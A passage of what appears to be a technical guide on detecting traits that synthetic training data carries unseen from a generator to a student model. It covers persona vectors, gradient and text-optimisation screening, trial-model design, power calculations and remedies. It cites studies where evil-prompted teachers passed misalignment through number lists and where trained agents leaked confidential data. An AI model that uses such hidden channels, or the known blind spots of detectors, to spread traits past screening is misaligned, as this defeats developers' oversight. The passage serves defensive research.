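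These papers measured favouritism towards students and didn't test whether a judge can find bias in a dataset. It is still reasonable to infer that a related judge shares the generator's blind spots, because a model that rates a habit as good writing is unlikely to flag it as a fault. A developer can measure the problem by planting known cases. Suppose a batch contains 50 planted biased examples and 950 clean ones, and the judge flags 30 of the biased examples and 19 of the clean ones. It has missed 40% of the planted examples, and more than a third of its flags are false. The test doesn't measure how well the judge detects kinds of bias the developer didn't plant.

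### Searching for signals a reader cannot see

The remaining methods use a model to measure the dataset. For most of them, the natural choice is the student before training, so a developer who fine-tunes a commercial model through an interface usually can't run these methods.

| Method | Access needed | Must the trait be named first? | Evidence on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection onto persona vectors | Activations | Yes | Responds to false statements whether or not they do much harm |
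| Simulated training effect | Activations, and the ability to change them | A question about it must be | None on four comparisons with normal data |
| Log-linearity score | Probabilities of existing text | Yes | Not measured |
| Gradient correlation | Activations and gradients | Yes | Not measured |
| Text optimisation | Gradients and generated text | No | Almost none on random preference data |

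A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait such as dishonesty, calculated from the average difference between a model's activations with and without the trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Persona vectors* (2025), proposed running a dataset through the model before training and measuring how far the activations lie along each vector. With a matched control,

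projection = (average activation on the dataset − average activation on the control) · v

where v is the persona vector. A positive value suggests that training will push the student towards the trait.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested this with eight vectors. They first made datasets of increasingly wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. Within each subject, as the answers got more wrong, the projections for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism rose, and so did the misalignment of the trained students. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60%. But the method failed to separate the two kinds of false-fact data. Both scored higher than their true controls for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, by similar amounts, although one kind did more harm. The projection had detected falsehood, which happened to rise with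 harm in the first experiment.

Wang and colleagues simulate the effect of training. They average the model's activations at the last token of each example, multiply the average by a strength α, and add it to the model's activations while it answers test questions. If the model names pandas more often as its favourite animal, they predict that training will have the same effect. On Qwen3-14B, the simulation took 449 seconds for the panda data, compared with 2,519 for training.

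| Data built to favour | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two forecasts were close, one had the right direction but missed most of the effect, and one was badly wrong. Wang and colleagues report the best result over a range of α values, but a developer can't choose α that way before knowing the outcome. They also leave mixtures of biased and normal examples to later work, although most patches would be mixtures.

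### Adding up weak evidence

The score that Aden-Ali and colleagues used to select preference pairs can also be turned on a finished dataset. For a question x, an answer y and a system prompt s that describes the suspected trait,

score = log P(y | s, x) − log P(y | x)

A positive score means the trait would make the answer more likely. The score for a preference pair is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The calculation uses only the probabilities a model assigns to existing text, so it needs no gradients.

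They argue that such scores add up because the logarithm of P(y | s, x) behaves approximately like an inner product of two vectors, one for the system prompt and one for the question and answer. Each example then points slightly towards or away from the trait, and training moves the student in the direction of the sum. In a hypothetical case, scores average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single score is too noisy to be useful, but over 10,000 examples the standard error of the average is 0.005, which puts 0.02 four standard errors above zero.

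The sign of the average score has a clear meaning only when the model itself wrote the answers. Let P₁ be the model's distribution of answers with the trait prompt and P₀ its distribution without it. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, prove that if the prompted model wrote the answers, the expected score is D(P₁ ‖ P₀), which is never negative. By the same reasoning, if the unprompted model wrote them, the expected score is −D(P₀ ‖ P₁), which is never positive. Neither result holds for answers written by people or by another model. Cheerful customer-service text might score above zero for a love of owls because the owl prompt makes the model more cheerful, so the developer would also need to score comparable clean text.

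Liu, Dong and colleagues also measured how well a closely related score predicts what a student learns. For individual examples, the score's correlation with the effect of one training step was only 0.05 to 0.27. When they sorted the examples into ten groups by score and trained a student on each, the correlation between a group's average score and the student's movement towards the trait was 0.77 to 0.85. The Qwen students' behaviour clearly followed the scores. Among the Llama students, only the top group stood out for the owl trait, and the groups barely differed for malicious answers. The score is therefore better suited to ranking batches than to deleting individual examples, and it may fail for some students.

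Screening is also less established for SFT data than for preference data. Aden-Ali and colleagues warn that selection may work less well on SFT data because the examples are less diverse and all point towards some other behaviour. Ye and colleagues used the SFT version of selection to build one dataset for each of eight behaviours, and only four had the intended effect. The lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, mention detection only as a future use, to find unauthorised fine-tuning rather than imported bias.

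### Comparing gradients with steering vectors

A gradient shows how a model's activations would have to change to make a text more likely. If a steering vector shifted the generator's activations while the generator wrote a text, the gradients on that text should point along the same line as the vector. Hadley and Gultepe averaged the gradients over number lists from steered generators and calculated the cosine similarity between the average and the steering vectors for different animals.

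In Gemma, the similarity was clearly highest for the animal the teacher favoured. The pattern was weaker in Llama. When teachers got their preference from a prompt, the gradients did not reveal it in either model. The average activations did not reveal the preference even when teachers were steered. Developers prompt generators far more often than they steer them, so the method fails in the more common case. Hadley and Gultepe add that they would probably not have identified the hidden animals without the correct vectors to compare against.

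### Putting a hidden trait into words

Text optimisation searches for a system prompt that would explain the data. It keeps the model's weights fixed and looks for the prompt s that minimises the average of −log P(y | s, x) over the dataset. If the generator wrote under a system prompt, the average is lowest when s is that prompt, just as the loss in supervised fine-tuning is lowest when the student matches its teacher. With enough data and a perfect search, the developer would recover that prompt even with no prior suspicion of it.

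A perfect search is impossible, so *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* introduces an approximate one called SALVE. It first learns 128 vectors that replace a system prompt and make the data as likely as possible. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt in words. The model often replies with something generic, so SALVE builds the reply sentence by sentence, keeping the four versions that best predict a sample of 256 examples.

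SALVE produced a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists from Qwen teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. An earlier method that also asks the model for words did so in 7 of 20, and seven other search methods never did. When the researchers diluted the lists with unbiased numbers, SALVE began to name the animal at about the concentration where students began to acquire the preference. It also named the animal in data that barely affected Llama students, but the same data did pass on the preference once the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt.

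SALVE was much less reliable for steered teachers. For preference pairs selected for flattery or malice, a language model read each recovered prompt and guessed how the student would change. It rarely guessed either trait from prompts recovered from random pairs, but for most students it guessed the correct trait from at least one prompt recovered from the selected pairs. Other prompts revealed little, such as one from the flattery data that just offered a friend a good film. Even revealing prompts could contain invented details. The language model guessed flattery every time from a prompt that promised only compliments, but that prompt also included a warning about being "very judgmental about carbs". A developer who didn't already suspect a particular trait would have to decide which part of the prompt to believe.

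Researchers had deliberately planted a trait in each of these datasets. A single prompt can express only a dataset's strongest effects, and in an ordinary patch the strongest effect should be the lesson the developer meant to teach. SALVE might then describe that lesson accurately but omit a weaker trait that came with it.

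## Testing a synthetic dataset on a trial model

After screening a dataset, a developer still has to find out what a student learns from it. The direct way is to train a trial model, a copy of the student that the developer tests and then discards.

### Which models to compare

The developer starts every copy from the same checkpoint and trains it with the same settings. Only one part of the training data differs:

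- the patch
- the same prompts, answered by a second generator
- the same prompts, with answers that people wrote or edited
- no patch

Comparing the patch with the second generator's answers isolates the effect of the choice of generator. But if both generators have the same stereotype, this comparison shows no difference, and the developer has to compare the patch with the human answers. Human editors may leave in a bias they don't notice, so answers people write from scratch are a better control if the developer can afford them.

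Measuring the effect of the prompts separately requires an extra dataset in which the first generator answers different prompts. Askin and colleagues made this comparison with misaligned teachers and a Llama-3.1-8B student. After supervised fine-tuning on the teachers' answers to general prompts, the student gave misaligned answers 57.6% of the time. After fine-tuning on the same teachers' answers to mathematics problems, the rate was 25.6%, even though the mathematics dataset was over six times as large. The original model's rate was 6.7%.

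Fine-tuning itself can also change a model, whatever the data. Comparing a copy trained on human answers with an unpatched copy gives a rough estimate of this effect, but training on human text has other effects too. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on harmless human-written answers and found that it complied with many more unsafe requests. Fine-tuning the model on its own answers to the same questions weakened its safety far less. A copy trained on the student's own answers therefore comes closest to isolating the effect of fine-tuning itself.

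Dixit (2026) ran a similar trial in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote about 1,000 harmless examples of an agent using tools on the same tasks. Dixit trained Llama 3.3 70B on each set and measured how often each trained model leaked confidential information in a staged test.

| Training data | Leaking |
|---|---|
| Gemini's examples | 15.5% |
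| Claude's examples | 11.0% |
| A public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| None | 4.6% |

Using Gemini instead of Claude accounted for 4.5 points of the 10.9-point rise with Gemini's examples. The public dataset also produced a 2.7-point rise, so fine-tuning on tool use may explain that much. The public dataset covered different tasks, so the remaining 3.7 points could come from the tasks or from something Gemini and Claude share. The test used a single prompt, and another prompt might change the ranking of the generators.

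### What to measure

The developer first measures the weakness the patch is meant to repair. The test questions must be new, and some should look quite unlike the patch, because training on data that resembles a test can hide a fault that remains elsewhere. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread more easily to new subjects than to new kinds of request. A model patched with medical advice should therefore be tested on financial advice, which is a new subject, and on summaries and criticism, which are new kinds of request.

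The other measures cover what the patch might have brought with it:

- **Gaps between groups.** The developer should record each group's score as well as the gap, which can narrow because the model got worse for everyone.
- **Opinions.** Multiple-choice questions need a second run with the options reversed, to separate an opinion from a habit of choosing certain positions.
- **Variety.** Every model answers the same prompts the same number of times, and the developer compares the variety among acceptable answers.
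- **Traits found in the generator.** The list should include related traits, because a student can gain one of these more strongly than the teacher's own, as *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* reports.

The form of the test also matters. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained student models on number lists generated by a teacher model that was instructed to be evil in its system prompt. The students gave many more unsafe answers to open questions. But when asked for something harmful, they were about as likely as before to begin with a refusal such as "Sorry", so a test that counted refusals would have missed the change.

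Average scores cannot replace these measures. Dixit's student models leaked at widely different rates, yet none lost accuracy on MMLU, and their results on four broad safety benchmarks worsened by mostly similar amounts. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, mostly on generated reasoning. Their best early version scored 76.5% on a Greek test, against the original model's 77.2%. But the fine-tuned models almost always reasoned in Greek, which the original never did in 1,000 attempts.

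Perplexity averages over every token, which makes it even less sensitive. Suppose one token in 200 is "he" or "she", each correct half the time, and a patch moves the student from a 50% probability of "he" to 70%. The student's loss on those tokens rises from 0.693 to 0.780, but its average loss over all tokens rises by only 0.0004, which would raise a perplexity of 16.00 to 16.01.

### How many answers the test needs

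Suppose the student gives a biased answer 10% of the time without the patch, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 15%. Power is the chance of detecting a real rise of this size. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of answers from each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 682

where p₁ is 0.10, p₂ is 0.15, and the constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the significance level and the power. A slightly more exact formula gives 686, so about 690 answers per model is a sensible plan. Detecting a rise to 12% would take about 3,800.

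These answers must be independent, but repeated answers to the same question are correlated. If that correlation is 0.2 and the developer collects ten answers per question, the total must grow by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 1,930 answers across 193 questions.

### Why one trained model is not enough

The calculation shows whether two particular models differ, but another training run on the same data could produce a different model. A random seed sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos changed only the seed, their Qwen model scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This spread was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured from single runs. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found, the share of unsafe requests a model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% across five seeds.

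For 90% power, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate the number of seeds per dataset as

seeds = 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ]²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference to detect. With their σ of 4.4 points, a 6.3-point difference needs about 11 seeds and a 3.2-point difference about 40. Their estimate of σ is itself uncertain, since three runs are compatible with anything from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

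Some measures are much steadier. The same three Qwen models all reasoned in Greek, with typical lengths of 132 to 152 words. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) reports a standard deviation of only 0.003 across three seeds for a measure of bias in a model's internal activations. A steady measure is useful only if it tracks the behaviour that worries the developer. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) also compares bias scores across three seeds, using their average and a majority vote on the direction of the bias. The vote on its own is weak evidence, since two seeds out of three will often agree by chance.

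In the 10% to 15% example, 690 answers per model leave a standard error of about 1.3 points for each model. If the seeds add a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two single models has a standard error of 4.6 points, nearly as large as the 5-point rise. Doubling the number of answers reduces that standard error only to 4.4 points. Training seven seeds per dataset, with 690 answers from each, reduces it to 1.7 points and restores roughly 80% power.

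Testing many traits makes false alarms more likely. If a developer tests 20 unrelated traits at the 5% level and the patch affects none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Dividing the 5% threshold by 20 brings that chance below 5%, but raises the number of answers in the simple calculation from 690 to about 1,300. A developer who needs to use fewer answers can name a few important traits in advance and retest any other surprising result with new questions and seeds.

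### A decision rule

The developer should set a limit for each measure before training and compare it with the measure's 95% confidence interval. A measure passes if the whole interval is within the limit, fails if the whole interval is outside it, and is otherwise undecided. A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that a patch is safe, because the trial may have been too small to detect harm.

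The invented results below are differences in percentage points, with intervals in brackets. The first row compares each student with the one trained without a patch, and the other rows compare each student with the one trained on human-edited answers.

| Measure | Limit | Patch | Second generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the patch should correct | At least 10 fewer | −16 (−20 to −12): pass | −15 (−19 to −11): pass |
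| Biased answers | At most 5 more | +10 (+6 to +14): fail | 0 (−4 to +4): pass |
| Accuracy gap between groups | At most 3 wider | +0.5 (−1.5 to +2.5): pass | 0 (−2 to +2): pass |
| Political leaning | At most 4 either way | +1 (−1 to +3): pass | +3 (0 to +6): undecided |
| Share of distinct answers | At most 10 lower | −5 (−8 to −2): pass | −6 (−9 to −3): pass |

The developer rejects the first generator's patch, although it corrects slightly more errors than the second's. The second generator answered the same prompts without raising the rate of biased answers, so the first generator is the likely source of the bias. The second patch isn't ready for use either, because its political shift could be as large as 6 points. Training more models with different random seeds would narrow the uncertainty in that estimate.

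Requiring a patch to pass every measure protects against accepting a bad one. If a patch truly exceeds one of the limits, it will pass that measure at most about 2.5% of the time, however many other measures there are. But the requirement also makes good patches more likely to be rejected. If a good patch has an 80% chance of passing each of five unrelated measures, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five at the first attempt. The developer would need about 96% power on each measure to raise that to 80%.

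### Whether a small trial predicts full training

A trial on part of a dataset can miss a trait that the whole dataset passes on. In the experiment with the evil teacher, Dong and colleagues varied the number of lists in the training data.

| Number lists | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Control, from a teacher without the evil prompt | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 10.7% |
| 20,000 | 23.0% |
| 40,000 | 33.7% |

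A small trial can also show the wrong trait. With few lists, a teacher that preferred tigers could produce a student that preferred lions. In tests of 16 animals, the student's preference rose most for the teacher's animal in 2 cases with 1,000 lists and in 14 with 40,000. Repeating a small sample can't replace using the full dataset, because the effect grew with the number of different lists even when the total amount of training stayed fixed. A developer who can't run a full-size trial should at least train on several dataset sizes and check whether the trait is still getting stronger as the dataset grows.

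The trial model should also be the actual student. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found almost no hidden transfer in a Ministral model, but clear transfer in Gemma and more in Qwen. When Tang and colleagues trained students on teachers' token probabilities, Pythia-160M passed a preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. A trial on the smallest model in the family would therefore have missed a trait that larger students could learn.

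An early checkpoint is an equally poor stand-in. In the number-list experiments by Tang and colleagues, transfer between copies of the same checkpoint stayed weak for much of pretraining and then rose sharply, at a different time in each model. The early teachers already had strong preferences, so the strength of those preferences alone does not explain the later rise.

Small models can help rank datasets by general quality. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared 23 pretraining datasets on small and large models. At ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75, and a slight change in the rate could reverse the ranking of two datasets. At much lower rates, the correlation rose above 0.92. But the largest models had a billion parameters, and the study measured prediction error and benchmark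 accuracy, not bias. A low learning rate also keeps a model close to its starting point, which could hide an imported trait.

The trial should also use the planned bias ratio. In Li and colleagues' biography experiments, the highest ratio did not always produce the largest hiring disparity, so a developer can't test at 50% and scale the result down to 5%. Other data in the mixture can affect which traits appear. When Dong and colleagues gave a teacher model both a favourite animal and a favourite plant, the preference that came second in its prompt passed on weakly at first and emerged only with more data.

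Later reinforcement learning can remove one difference between students trained on different teachers' answers and leave another. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained a Qwen model on each of three teachers' answers to the same questions about long documents, then applied reinforcement learning to two of these students. CL-bench tests the skill that the training targeted, and CL-bench Life is a related test.

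| Teacher | CL-bench, before and after | CL-bench Life, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 19.8% to 24.5% | 10.4% to 9.1% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 22.8% to 24.6% | 12.6% to 13.8% |

After reinforcement learning, the choice of teacher no longer affected results on the main test but had a larger effect on the related one. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also used reinforcement learning and reduced the share of answers in the wrong format from 24% to 2.5%, but the habit of reasoning in Greek remained at 98.2%. The developer therefore has to repeat the trial's measurements after the last stage of training, especially since a dataset's effect depends on the training method.

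### Forecasting the loss of rare cases

When developers plan to train repeatedly on generated data, a trial of one round does not directly show what will happen after six. In November, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, proposed a way to forecast the loss of rare cases without running every planned sequence:

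1. Train new generators for one round on datasets with different numbers of rare cases, and measure how often each generator produces such cases.
2. Calculate how many rare cases the next training set is likely to contain. With m real and s generated examples, the number is Binomial(m, r) + Binomial(s, g), where r is the share of rare cases in real data and g is the generator's share.
3. Combine the two steps into a table of probabilities for moving from one number of rare cases to another in a single round.
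4. Apply the table once for each planned round, then estimate the chance that the final generator has lost too many rare cases.

In the main experiments, a generator counted as failing if it produced typical rare cases less than half as often as they occurred in the real data. One test used two-dimensional points, and rare cases made up 5% of the real data. Each round used 40 real and 88 generated examples, with noise added to the generated ones. The forecast risk of failure after six rounds was 25.6%, and the observed rate was 26.4%.

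The average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points for nine of the ten kinds of generator, and 16.4 for the tenth. The tenth, a standard version of the image-generation method DDIM, produced more outliers with each round, so its behaviour in one round was a poor guide to the next.

The researchers also tested small pictures of clothing, with bags as the rare class at 20% of the real data. After six rounds with noise added, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their expected share. Developers could not have detected this loss by counting bags alone. Developers of text patches could likewise check whether generated examples of a rare group still include its typical members.

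The forecast takes more computation than its name suggests. The datasets for the first step came partly from pilot sequences of up to five rounds, and forecasting the clothing results to within 4 points took 5,694 training runs. That many runs is feasible for tiny generators but not for large language models, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the method on the latter.

### When the whole trial is worth its cost

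Training on four datasets with seven seeds each takes 28 runs. That many runs are easiest to justify when the model will affect decisions about people, when the patch contains advice or opinions that can't be checked, or when the developer will reuse the data in many later models. There is also good reason to do them when the generator was fine-tuned from the student's own checkpoint, because screening is least likely to find the traits that such a generator passes on.

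A template that produces arithmetic problems with known answers needs much less testing. Training one student with the patch and one without would reveal only a large side effect. For intermediate cases, the developer can begin with two or three seeds of each and add the other datasets only if a difference appears or the intervals remain too wide.

### What to do after a failed trial

Deleting the offending examples may achieve little. Dixit also trained a student on examples in which the agent sometimes took harmful actions, and the student leaked information 24.9% of the time. After Gemini removed every harmful action from the data, the rate was still 24.6%. Generating harmless examples from the start lowered it to 15.5%, so rewriting the generator's instructions and regenerating the data is more promising than filtering.

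If the second generator passed the trial, switching to it is the simplest remedy. The strongest model is not always the best generator. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Kimi-K3 had the highest CL-bench score of the teachers, at 27.0%, but its student had the lowest score of the students, at 19.7%.

Mixing several generators dilutes a bias that only one of them has, but not a bias they share, and it may bring in traits from each. When Dong and colleagues combined data from teachers that put the animal first and teachers that put the plant first, the student acquired both preferences more evenly.

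Lowering the share of generated data weakens the repair as well as the bias, and sometimes it barely reduces the bias. In Naseh and colleagues' experiment, ten censored answers among about a thousand examples were enough to make a model censor most questions about Taiwan. Lowering the share therefore suits a dataset that corrects far more errors than it needs to and only slightly exceeds a limit on bias.

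Human-written text avoids the generator's habits but costs more. It also needs its own trial, as shown by the safety losses that Fraser and colleagues measured. If people can write only a few hundred answers, the developer should use those answers where the generator failed, such as in biographies of the group it stereotyped.

Whichever remedy the developer chooses, the next attempt should start from the original student, not from the failed trial model. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that traits usually stayed level or faded over repeated supervised fine-tuning, but that repeated preference training could strengthen them. Restarting from the base model each time removed that effect. The developer also needs new test questions, because picking the best of five patches on the same questions favours one that scored well by chance.
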